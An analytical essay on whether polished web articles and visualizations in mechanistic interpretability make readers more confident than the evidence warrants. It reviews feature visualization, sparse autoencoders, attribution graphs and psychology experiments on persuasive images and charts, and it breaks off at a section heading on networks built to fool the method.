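# Whether Polished Visual Explanations Make Interpretability Claims More Persuasive Than the Evidence Warrants

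## What interpretability articles show, and the worry about them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Engineers choose how a network learns, but the learning procedure sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody knows in advance what those numbers will compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the work *mechanistic* when it examines these internal computations instead of only comparing inputs with outputs.

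Since 2017, much of the best-known mechanistic interpretability work has been published as web articles with generated images, galleries of examples and interactive diagrams. Barez and colleagues credit the early articles with laying the foundation of the modern field. Critics worry that such good pictures may leave readers more convinced than the research warrants.

### What the figures depict

A *unit* is a single neuron or a channel, which is a set of neurons that apply the same computation at every position in an image. A unit's *activation* is a number that is high for some inputs and low or zero for others. Many of the classic examples come from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. One of its units activates strongly on various kinds of balls.

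A *feature* is the property of the input that researchers say a unit, or a combination of units, represents. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of InceptionV1 units that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit responds to a different orientation, so its feature is "curve at this orientation". Other units are harder to describe. One in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and researchers call such a unit *polysemantic*. Because of polysemantic units, researchers often look for features in *directions*, which are weighted sums of the activations of many units.

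Interpretability papers define "feature" differently. The glossary of Olah and colleagues defines a feature as any scalar function of the input, and a *meaningful* feature as one that responds to a property a person could articulate. Barez and colleagues require the activation both to predict the presence of a concept and to have a causal effect on what the network does with it. The claim that a network contains a feature for dogs can therefore be modest or strong, and the same picture of a dog could illustrate either.

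A *dataset example* is a real input that illustrates what activates a unit or feature, and the *top-activating examples* are those with the highest activations. A *feature visualization* is an artificial image made by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase a chosen unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) applies both methods to one InceptionV1 unit. The first optimized image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer might well have concluded that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated a varied set of images. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, so they widened the description to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with that description, though one showed a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate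 the unit.

For language models the dataset examples are mostly passages of text, and the features usually come from a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first one's activations as a short list of active features out of a very large dictionary. If $h$ stands for the activations at one place in the model, $z$ for the feature activations that the autoencoder computes from them, and $D$ for the dictionary, training in the standard version minimizes the average over many inputs of

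$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction of $h$. The second penalizes feature activity, which keeps most entries of $z$ at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Neither term refers to meaning, so a person or another language model labels each feature afterwards by reading inputs on which it is active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained such autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge became famous. According to Anthropic, it activates on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, among other inputs.

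An *attribution graph* is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with an unfinished sentence that asks for the capital of whichever state Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly finishes it with "Austin". In the published diagram, an arrow leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas. Others lead from "capital" to "say a capital", and the two routes meet at "say Austin". The researchers compute such graphs on a more interpretable substitute for the model, prune them, and merge related features by hand into the labelled boxes that readers see. They take this graph as evidence that the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step, and that it also uses a shortcut that skips this step.

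### Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread

Two publications carried most of this work. One was Distill, a volunteer-edited online journal for machine learning. The post that announced its launch, *Distill* (Nielsen, 2017), described the ideal article as a medium in which readers work directly with machine learning models. The journal's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, says the PDF holds such communication back and gives examples of what a web page can do instead. In one, readers feed handwriting to a network and watch its activations in real time.

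The editors suspended the journal in July 2021. In their farewell, *Distill Hiatus* (2021), they wrote that they had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping with diagrams, writing style and overall presentation. They had come to think that the main obstacle to more such articles was this effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it requires.

Anthropic's interpretability team has published on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, since December 2021. (A *circuit* is a group of features together with the weights that connect them.) The team says on the home page that interpretability research "benefits a lot from interactive articles" and that it would previously have submitted its work to Distill. The latest entry in RSS Parrot's copy of the site's feed is from July 2026. The site carries both full-length articles and informal notes. *Circuits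 Updates* (2025) asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting.

The articles have good reason to use custom figures, because they explain large sets of numbers that have no natural appearance. For example, the connection between an early curve detector and a later one in InceptionV1 is a five-by-five grid of weights, which a table would show as 25 decimals. When Olah and colleagues draw the grid in colour, the strong positive weights lie along a curve, and the reader sees at once how the later unit could build on the earlier one. Attribution graphs are too large and tangled to print whole, so Lindsey and colleagues put simplified diagrams in the text and link them to an interactive version, which they warn takes some time to learn.

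Readers enjoy these articles. When Anthropic published its two attribution-graph articles, Willison (2025), a software developer and widely read blogger, praised their "glorious" web pages and inline interactive diagrams and asked for more. Someone can admire a format without believing every claim presented in it, but the worry is that this admiration makes readers more likely to believe the claims.

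### Leavitt and Morcos on the feeling of comprehension

The fullest early statement of the worry is *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), a position paper by two researchers at Facebook AI Research. It begins with a case where intuition fails even without graphics. A Gaussian distribution in a thousand dimensions has nearly all of its mass in a thin shell at a roughly constant distance from the centre, like the skin of a soap bubble. One would expect the mass to pile up around the centre, as it does in a one-dimensional bell curve and its two-dimensional equivalent. Neural networks operate in spaces with very many dimensions, so an explanation that feels right because it resembles something in two or three dimensions deserves suspicion.

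They argue that visualization makes the problem worse because "an evocative graphic can elicit a strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it is faithful to what it depicts. They cite several Distill articles, including *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In*, among their examples of rich and stimulating visualizations.

This allure is one of five impediments that Leavitt and Morcos list. The chief one is a shortage of concrete hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Researchers also do too little to verify the principles behind their methods, such as the assumption that a property of a single neuron matters to what the whole network does. They quantify too little as well. Inspecting pictures by eye cannot cover all the models, inputs and settings that a general claim includes, and it can lead researchers to cherry-pick, deliberately or not. They may also see in the pictures what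 they already believed. Finally, many studies offer explanations meant for humans without testing in a controlled experiment whether humans learn anything from them.

They argue that two underlying assumptions too often go unverified. One is that the method faithfully represents meaningful properties of the model. Their main example is the saliency map, a heatmap laid over an input to mark the parts that mattered most to the network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2018 that many saliency methods gave nearly the same heatmap after they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. Such a map looks sensible because it traces the edges in the photograph, which people find salient anyway, but it carries little information about the network.

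The other assumption is that the examples faithfully represent the phenomenon they illustrate. When the examples are single units, an image may be a poor guide to the unit's general behaviour, and the unit may be a poor guide to the network's behaviour, even when an article presents a gallery of ten beautiful units.

They advise researchers to "question their wow" and to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels. Researchers can put examples in context by setting them beside a baseline, such as the output of a plain edge detector, or by reporting where they fall in the full distribution of the relevant quantity.

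Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step and say that, other things being equal, an intuitive method is strictly better than an unintuitive one. They object to researchers stopping there. Olah and colleagues had already described in Distill an anxiety in the field that its work was "too qualitative", and answered that the discovery of cells under the microscope was a qualitative result too.

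### Confidence and warrant

The worry depends on distinguishing a reader's *confidence*, which is how sure the reader becomes, from *warrant*, which is how sure the evidence entitles anyone to be. A psychologist could measure confidence, but warrant depends on what the researchers did and what they found.

Curve detectors are a useful example because Olah and colleagues give seven separate arguments that these units detect curves. Images optimized to activate the units contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. The units respond as expected to synthetic curves. When the researchers rotate a photograph, one unit's activation falls as its neighbour's rises. The researchers can read a method for detecting curves from the incoming weights, later units use the output in ways that make sense for curves, and a version with weights set by hand behaves much like the original.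 If one reader studies all seven arguments and another glances at a single optimized image, both might end up nearly certain that the units detect curves. The claim may well be true, but only the first reader has enough evidence to be that confident.

Showing that readers are too confident in a claim would not show that the claim is false, because an article can make a true claim without giving readers adequate grounds for it. Readers can also be less confident than the evidence warrants, as when a paper presents strong evidence so dully that readers doubt it.

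One account of a study can be more confident than another account of the same work justifies. In announcing *Feature Visualization* (2017), Google Research said that the researchers could now visualize what every neuron in a strong vision model detects. In the article itself, which presents the same images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert caution that genuine examples can still mislead by showing only one facet of what a feature represents.

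This difference matters when people rely on interpretability to judge whether an AI system is safe. Barez and colleagues treat false confidence as perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception. The finding may be accurate, but a reader who applies it to the other 70% is concluding more than the team found.

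### The argument in four premises

The complaint about polished articles comes out most clearly as an argument:

1. Polish raises readers' confidence independently of the evidence.
2. Images and diagrams can show something other than what the network does.
3. Authors select the examples, which are often untypical of the cases that the claim covers.
4. Readers cannot see enough of the rest to correct for this.

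Therefore, readers' confidence exceeds the warrant.

Leavitt and Morcos do not present their argument this way, and the premise about what readers can see is stronger than anything they say. Each premise also needs some explaining.

*Polish* must mean the aspects of presentation that a designer could change without changing the evidence, such as layout, colour, smooth animation and fluent prose. Otherwise the first premise is trivial, since better evidence often comes with better figures. An interactive figure that lets readers inspect units the article doesn't discuss gives them more evidence, and to that extent it is more than polish.

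For the second premise, Leavitt and Morcos borrow a thought experiment from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár. It involves a unit that responds to random noise, the kind of image that looks like television static. An optimizer searching for the unit's ideal input may return a plain grey square. The square is the exact centre of the noise distribution, but because of the soap-bubble geometry, almost no actual sample of noise looks like it. The optimizer's result is correct, but it would give a viewer the wrong idea of what the unit responds to. Diagrams can mislead by simplifying, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their own as "highly distilled and subjectively determined".

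The third premise does not accuse anyone of dishonesty. *Feature Visualization* states in a caption that its images of random directions were hand-picked for interpretability. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the case studies come from the successes, and that these are "undoubtedly a biased sample". Selection can also enter through a label. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the concern that naming a feature after its strongest examples, as with the Golden Gate Bridge, gives "a false sense of security" about the rest of its activity.

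The argument needs its fourth premise because of disclosures like these. A reader who knows that the examples are favourable could in principle discount them, but to discount by the right amount, the reader would need some idea of what the omitted cases look like. From a success rate of one in four, a reader can learn only what share of cases failed. Articles vary in how many of the omitted cases a reader can inspect; *Feature Visualization*, for example, has an appendix with images for every channel.

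The first premise is a claim about human psychology. If it is false, an unfaithful image would mislead readers just as much in a plain PDF, and making the web pages plainer would not protect them. The second and third premises are about networks and the methods for studying them. If both are false, so that the figures are faithful and the examples typical, then polish only makes a sound claim easier to believe. It might even raise an overly sceptical reader's confidence to the level the evidence warrants.

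## Whether presentation by itself makes readers more confident

To test whether polish raises confidence independently of the evidence, psychologists usually take a short piece of scientific writing, add something that contributes nothing to the argument, and compare readers' ratings with and without it. Most of the relevant experiments concern brains and charts, so applying their results to articles about neural networks takes some care.

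### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). Readers rated explanations of psychological findings such as the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation, that people judge their own knowledge better than other people's, only restated the finding. Some readers also saw a remark that brain scans tie the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe. This doesn't explain the effect, since any mental process involves some part of the brain.

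The readers were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts, and all three groups preferred the good explanations. According to the summary in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), the irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations. The experts were not impressed by it and rated good explanations lower when they contained it.

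The effect has mostly replicated. In a preregistered online study, Väth and colleagues had 430 people rate up to four explanations each on a scale from −3 to 3. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that less expert readers gave, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. Unlike in the 2008 study, it helped good explanations about as much as bad ones. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants also found a mild effect. But the effect can reverse for a particular text. When 887 undergraduates in the same researchers' classes each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2, the good explanation scored 0.83 alone and 0.28 with brain scans added.

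These experiments show that people can like an explanation better for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found with 322 participants that longer explanations were also more satisfying, and that length and neuroscience contributed independently. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* later reported that people also prefer explanations that attach an empty label to the phenomenon. An interpretability article might do something uncomfortably similar. If a researcher explains a model's remark about a bridge by saying that its "bridge feature" was active, the label may add little unless there is independent evidence of what the feature does.

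Still, an irrelevant sentence about the brain changes what the text says, and a reader might reasonably take it for evidence, so it doesn't count as polish here. Most of these studies also measure how satisfying readers find an explanation, rather than how likely they think it is to be true. The meta-analysis found larger effects on satisfaction and on readers' sense of their own understanding than on how convincing they found the material.

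### Brain images

In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) gave 156 students three invented news articles whose conclusions did not follow from the data. One argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, then rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense. Articles with a brain image got the highest ratings, with an effect size of 0.26. The bar graph did not improve ratings of the reasoning, though students thought articles with either kind of picture were better written than those without one.

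The researchers then tested whether any complicated, colourful picture would have the same effect by showing another 128 students a brain image with one article and a topographical map of brain activity with another. The article with the brain image again scored higher, but the effect size was only 0.20, and the test statistic (1.85) was below the usual two-sided threshold of about 1.98. In a third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect criminals. Those who saw a brain image agreed more strongly that scans could serve as lie detectors, with an effect size of 0.40.

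That third result was the largest, but it did not replicate. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten repetitions of the experiment with a total of 1,971 people. When the team pooled their results with the original data, the image had almost no effect. It raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment. The team also ran five replications of the 2008 neuroscience experiment, using bad explanations. Pooled with the original data, these showed that adding a superfluous sentence about the brain raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.23 to 0.57).

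I think this refutes one version of the worry about pictures, in which anything that looks scientific wins readers over. Michael and colleagues point out that the BBC article already contained neuroscience language, so the image may have had little to add. They also speculate that a brain image is no more helpful than an ink blot to people who don't know where the frontal lobes are. Pictures that connect with what readers already know make material easier to understand, and people tend to treat that feeling of ease as a sign of truth.

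Interpretability images are more like the pictures that connect. Nobody needs training to see fur in an optimized image of fur.

 

### Charts

Charts seemed at first to have a large effect. In *Blinded with science* (2014), Tal and Wansink described a drug trial in which 87% of the control group had an illness, against 47% of the people who took the drug. According to Hot Air's *A persuasive chart showing how persuasive charts are* (2014), 68% of readers who saw only the text believed the drug worked, compared with 97% of those who also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that the chart had the most effect on people who said they believed in science. In another of the experiments, with 57 participants, those who saw the drug's chemical formula expected it to work for two hours longer than those who read a description in words.

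Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, ran four replications of a study co-written by Wansink, with 623 participants in all. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. Another reason to be wary of the original study is that Wansink later retracted some of his papers, as Discover's *Three Years Later* (2018) reported.

The replication also tested a more charitable explanation, that the chart helped people judge how well the drug worked. Dragicevic and Jansen found that the chart seemed to improve understanding, though probably only very slightly, and that it contributed more to understanding than to persuasion. A fall from 87% to 47% is good evidence that a drug works, so the readers who became convinced had moved towards the right answer. Even if the original effect were real, it would not show that charts make people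 overconfident.

*Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (Law, Lo and colleagues, 2021) avoided that problem by including claims that readers ought to doubt. Its 200 participants saw automated answers to questions such as why Mississippi has a high poverty rate. Each answer named a possible cause, which was sometimes reasonable, like low employment, and sometimes not, like a low rate of fatal car crashes as the cause of high mathematics scores. One group saw only the claim. A second also saw a scatterplot of the two variables, a third saw the scatterplot and a written description of the correlation, and a fourth saw all of this plus a warning that correlation is not causation.

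Adding a scatterplot raised average agreement with the unreasonable claims from −1.44 to −0.47 on a scale from −3 to 3, and with claims whose plausibility was hard to judge from 0.04 to 0.87. Agreement with reasonable claims hardly changed. In a follow-up with another 200 people and only reasonable claims, the scatterplot again made no detectable difference. The scatterplot therefore had the most influence on claims that readers had the most reason to doubt, as critics of polished articles fear.

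However, the scatterplot showed that the two variables were strongly correlated across the American states, which people who saw only the claim never learned. A strong correlation is some evidence for a causal link, though far from proof, so a careful reader might also have become a little less dismissive. To separate the effect of the picture from that of the information, the experimenters would have needed a group that read about the correlation without seeing the plot.

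The warning lowered agreement with the reasonable claims but did not detectably lower agreement with the unreasonable ones. Interpretability articles often contain warnings too, such as the statement by Lindsey and colleagues that their case studies are a biased sample. If readers respond to these warnings in the same way, they may become more cautious about reasonable claims without becoming more cautious about unreasonable ones.

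*Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* (Xiong, Shapiro et al., 2019) gives a cleaner test of presentation. In its experiment, 136 people saw the same data as a bar graph, a line graph, a scatterplot or text, then rated their agreement with a causal statement about it from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 76.6 for bar graphs, 71.3 for text, 68.4 for line graphs and 67.3 for scatterplots. The bar graph and the text contained identical information, so the 5.3-point gap between them is the best estimate of what the picture itself added, though their confidence intervals overlap. The plausibility of the causal statement explained about ten times as much of the variance in ratings as the format did.

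Simplification had a larger effect. In a second experiment, with 129 people and variables called only X and Y, Xiong and colleagues averaged the data within two, eight or sixteen groups before plotting it. The mean causal rating was 85 with two groups, 83 with eight and 64 with sixteen. Using fewer groups hides variation that might make a reader hesitate. Because grouping discards information, the experiment doesn't test polish alone, but it suggests that a clean figure may persuade mainly through what its designer has left out.

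Prior beliefs can easily outweigh the effects of presentation. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports two experiments in which people judged the same neuroscience study sound or unsound depending on whether its result agreed with what they already believed. Readers of interpretability articles may have fewer settled opinions about what a given unit detects, so presentation would have more influence on them. But many have opinions about whether networks are understandable at all.

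### Interactive explanations and interpretability tools

Many interpretability articles are interactive, so it matters whether interaction persuades readers. *Why Change My Design* (Lo, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested "explorable explanations", in which readers move sliders or press buttons to change a figure. The explanations were about misleading charts, such as bar charts whose vertical axis does not start at zero. The paper reports two experiments with 125 people each, only one of which measured persuasion.

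In that experiment, the researchers asked participants fifteen times to choose the better of two charts. Whenever participants picked the misleading one, the researchers showed them the corrected version and asked whether they would accept it. Some people saw only the correction, and others also got a short text alone or a text with highlighting, annotations, or an explorable figure. Participants accepted about 60% of the corrections, with no significant differences between the formats.

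This is weak evidence that interaction doesn't persuade. Each group had only 25 people, and some were left out of the analysis because they never chose a misleading chart. Even with all 25 in each group, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is far larger than any of the effects of brain images. In the other experiment, which measured learning, the median score on a test of spotting misleading charts rose from 19 to 27 out of 30. People who used the explorable figures did not improve significantly more than those who read only a short text.

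The nearest evidence from machine learning is *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), a study of how data scientists use two tools that explain a model's predictions with charts. One was a generalized additive model, which predicts by adding up a separate contribution from each input variable, so a user can plot each contribution as a curve. The other was SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the input variables. The researchers observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and that few could accurately describe what the visualizations showed.

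The study by Kaur and colleagues complicates the finding that experts see through irrelevant neuroscience. A data scientist may know a great deal about models in general and still misread a particular chart. The study is good evidence of misplaced confidence among trained people, but it does not identify polish as the cause, because it did not compare attractive charts with plain ones. Participants might have trusted the tools because of the graphics, because the software was popular, or because the output was a number from an established method.

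### Clarity as a reason to stop

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how presentation could mislead even intelligent and careful readers. People do not have time to investigate everything fully, so they need a cue for when to stop. Nguyen argues that the feeling of clarity often serves as one. When a matter feels clear, people assume they have understood it and turn their attention elsewhere.

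But people can feel that they understand something without understanding it. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which offer a ready explanation for almost anything, and the simple metrics that institutions use in place of complicated values. Someone who has stopped inquiring is unlikely to discover the mistake, because that would take more inquiry.

In interpretability, the account suggests a harm that ratings of agreement might miss. Two readers could both be 80% confident that Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Texas on the way to answering "Austin". If one of them found the simplified diagram so clear that she never opened the detailed graph, she would have lost the chance to revise her opinion. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a designer who tries to make a diagram clear will also make it feel complete.

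One objection is that real understanding usually feels clear too. If the two mostly go together, it is reasonable to treat the feeling of clarity as evidence of understanding. A reader who distrusted every clear explanation would have to distrust the best ones, and would still need another way to decide when to stop inquiring. Nguyen accepts that the feeling is a useful cue in ordinary conditions, but worries about material that someone has shaped to trigger it. Good teachers also shape their material this way, however, and they do it by removing real obstacles to understanding.

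Clarity can also encourage inquiry. Readers can't easily find fault with a claim they can't follow, and a critic can see from a clear diagram of a proposed mechanism exactly what to test. How often clarity leads readers to stop inquiring, and how often it leads them to return to the evidence, is an empirical question that a philosophical account can't settle.

### What an experiment on interpretability articles would have to measure

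None of these studies used an interpretability article. The case that polish makes readers of such articles overconfident therefore rests on analogy with other kinds of material, where the results are mixed. A direct experiment would compare two versions of one interpretability article, with the same evidence but different amounts of polish, and would not be especially hard to design.

To test whether presentation by itself makes readers more confident, experimenters would need a polished version and a plain version with the same claims, examples, numbers and caveats. If the polished version let readers look up further examples, the plain one would have to print those examples too, or the two versions would contain different amounts of evidence.

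Experiments on polish should also vary the strength of the evidence. Curve detectors would suit this well because one pair of articles, polished and plain, could present all seven of the arguments that Olah and colleagues give, while another pair could show only a single optimized image. If polish raised confidence equally in both pairs, its effect would not depend on the evidence. It would probably be helping readers recognize a good case if it raised confidence only in the pair with seven arguments. A comprehension test would help distinguish these effects, since readers who become more confident because they understood more have not been misled.

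To find out whether readers are *too* confident, the experimenters need claims that they can check. They could ask about inputs that the article doesn't show, for instance whether a unit will respond strongly to a particular photograph. Suppose a reader judges $n$ such claims, giving claim $i$ a probability $c_i$ of being true, and let $t_i$ be 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if not. The reader's overconfidence is then

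$$O = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - t_i).$$

A reader who gives an average probability of 0.9 to claims of which 60% are true has $O = 0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$. Polish does harm if it raises $O$ further above zero. If readers of the plain version were underconfident, with $O$ below zero, raising $O$ could make their confidence more accurate. This test needs many claims with similar evidence, because the share of them that are true gives a fair idea of how much confidence that evidence supports.

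The experimenters should also record what readers do before answering, such as whether they open an appendix or ask to see more cases. This would test Nguyen's suggestion directly, and it could reveal an effect of polish even if readers state the same probabilities.

The main practical obstacle is recruiting enough readers. An experiment needs roughly $16/d^2$ people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between them at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an effect of 0.4, the largest that McCabe and Castel reported, would take about 100 readers per version. The pooled effect of Michael and colleagues is a little over a tenth of a standard deviation, and detecting it would take more than a thousand per version. It is easy to recruit that many members of the public online, but much harder to recruit that many machine learning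 researchers, whose confidence matters more to the field. The experiment would need fewer researchers if each read one article in its polished version and a different one in its plain version, but some of them might then guess what the experiment was about.

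## Images made by optimization: what shapes them and what viewers learn

An optimization procedure produces every pixel of a feature visualization, and researchers choose the procedure's settings. How much confidence the image deserves therefore depends largely on how they made it.

### From noise to a picture

To visualize a unit, researchers begin with random noise and compute the *gradient* of the unit's activation with respect to the image. For every pixel and colour, the gradient gives the amount by which a small increase in that value would raise or lower the activation. The researchers adjust the whole image slightly in the direction that raises it, compute a new gradient, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Each step has the form

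$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x \big[ a(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t) \big],$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ is the activation and $\eta$ is the step size. $R$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural by some chosen standard, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

With $\lambda = 0$ the procedure raises the activation, but the result usually looks like static. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) ran it this way on the "bell pepper" output of the image classifier CaffeNet, they got what they call a "rubbish example".

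The objective alone does not favour images that people would recognize. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit multiplied each number by a weight and added up the results. Raising each number slightly where its weight is positive, and lowering it where the weight is negative, would increase the total. With so many numbers, shifts too small to notice could add up to a large change in the total. If the signs of the weights varied from pixel to pixel, the pattern of shifts would look like noise.

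*Feature Visualization* links the noisy patterns in optimized images to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them. The network's architecture is another part of the explanation, because many layers of an image classifier skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The researchers say they don't fully understand why the noise forms.

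### What a natural-looking image costs

Researchers get recognizable pictures by building in a preference for certain kinds of image, called a *prior* or *regularizer*. One kind of prior penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image a little at every step. This removes noise but also discourages real edges.

Another kind applies small random transformations before each step, so patterns that depend on the exact alignment of pixels no longer work. This favours images that activate the unit even when slightly shifted or tilted. For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, the researchers shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps. They also adjusted the image's spatial frequencies and a set of uncorrelated colours instead of its raw pixels. They could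 not tell whether this second change only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different images.

The strongest priors are learned. Researchers train a second network to generate realistic images and then search only among the images it can produce. This gives the most photorealistic results, but may make it unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the generator.

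*Feature Visualization* presents all these choices as a spectrum from unregularized optimization, which gives noise, to a search through real photographs. Photographs alone aren't enough, mainly because they can't separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. If the photographs that activate a unit most all show cows standing on grass, the unit might respond to either. An optimized image with a weak prior could show that the cause is grass by containing only grass. But a generator trained on thousands of photographs of cows on grass may add a cow anyway. A stronger prior therefore makes the image more natural but increases the risk of bringing back the confusion that optimization was supposed to remove.

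Viewers can't tell by looking where on this spectrum an image lies. Noise that strongly activates a unit is a true result about the unit, but people learn almost nothing from it. They can learn something from a crisp picture of a cow, though it may be about the prior rather than the unit.

Researchers have also tended to judge improvements by eye. *Feature Visualization* gives better visual quality as one reason for optimizing a classifier's raw class scores instead of its probabilities. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) describe past refinements that improved the method's "intuitive appeal". For one figure, they also chose the numbers of optimization steps that looked best, noting that there is no principled way to choose. If researchers tune a procedure until its images make sense to them, the fact that the images make sense is weak evidence that the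 procedure works, although the tuning doesn't make them false.

### The strongest input and a typical one

Even a perfect optimizer could return an unrepresentative image, because the most extreme case often differs from typical ones. Suppose someone tosses a coin sixteen times, with a 75% chance of heads each time. The single most probable sequence is all heads, but it comes up only about 1% of the time, and a typical run has around twelve heads.

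The grey square that Leavitt and Morcos borrowed from Huszár is a case of this, and Huszár was writing about the images in *Feature Visualization* in particular. The example appears in a blog post, *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*, and a little algebra shows how it works. Let $x$ be an image of $d$ numbers, each measured from mid-grey, and suppose that a unit's activation is the log-probability of that image under Gaussian noise with a variance of 1:

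$$a(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The activation is highest at $x = 0$, a uniform grey square. For a sample of noise, $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is close to $d$, so the activation is lower by about $d/2$, or roughly 75,000 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Huszár adds that blotchy noise, in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other, can have the same grey square as its most probable image. Two units tuned to visibly different textures could therefore have identical visualizations.

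Huszár concludes that optimized images have limited diagnostic value. When these images look different from the photographs that activate a unit, researchers should not assume they have misunderstood the unit.

However, the imagined unit does activate more on grey than on any sample of noise, so the visualization is accurate in that respect, but grey squares hardly ever occur among the unit's inputs. Some noise detectors would also behave differently. A unit that measured how close an image's contrast is to that of typical noise would give the grey square a low score, and optimizing an image for that unit could well produce something like static. Huszár says only that the best input "may look like" a grey square. The example proves that a unit's strongest input can be unrepresentative, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

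One remedy is to draw samples instead of looking for a maximum. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, list the mismatch with typical images among the biases of optimization, and propose sampling from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $\beta$ sets how much the activation counts. They prove that, of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to $p$ by a standard measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). In Huszár's example, if $p$ is itself Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, $q$ is Gaussian noise with a variance of $1/(1+\beta)$. At $\beta = 1$, a viewer would see static with about 70% of the usual contrast and would correctly conclude that the unit responds to static.

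Nobody can write down $p$ for real images, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. This model is a strong learned prior, so viewers again have to ask which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

### Tests with random weights and shuffled labels

A picture can also fail in a more basic way, by depending very little on what the network has learned. For example, some saliency maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights.

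In that test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), the researchers randomized the network layer by layer, starting at the output. Maps made from plain gradients and from a method called Grad-CAM changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, another popular method, hardly changed when the higher layers were randomized. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorize them. Such a network has learned no real connection between an image's content and its label, yet some methods still gave maps much like those for a properly trained network. The researchers also found a striking resemblance between the maps and the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training or labels.

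These tests don't carry over directly to feature visualization, which is meant to show what a unit responds to in general, not what mattered in one image. Geirhos and colleagues thought the method lacked a good sanity check. They examined its reliability by building networks that fool it, testing an ordinary network, and proving a theorem.

### Networks built to fool the method

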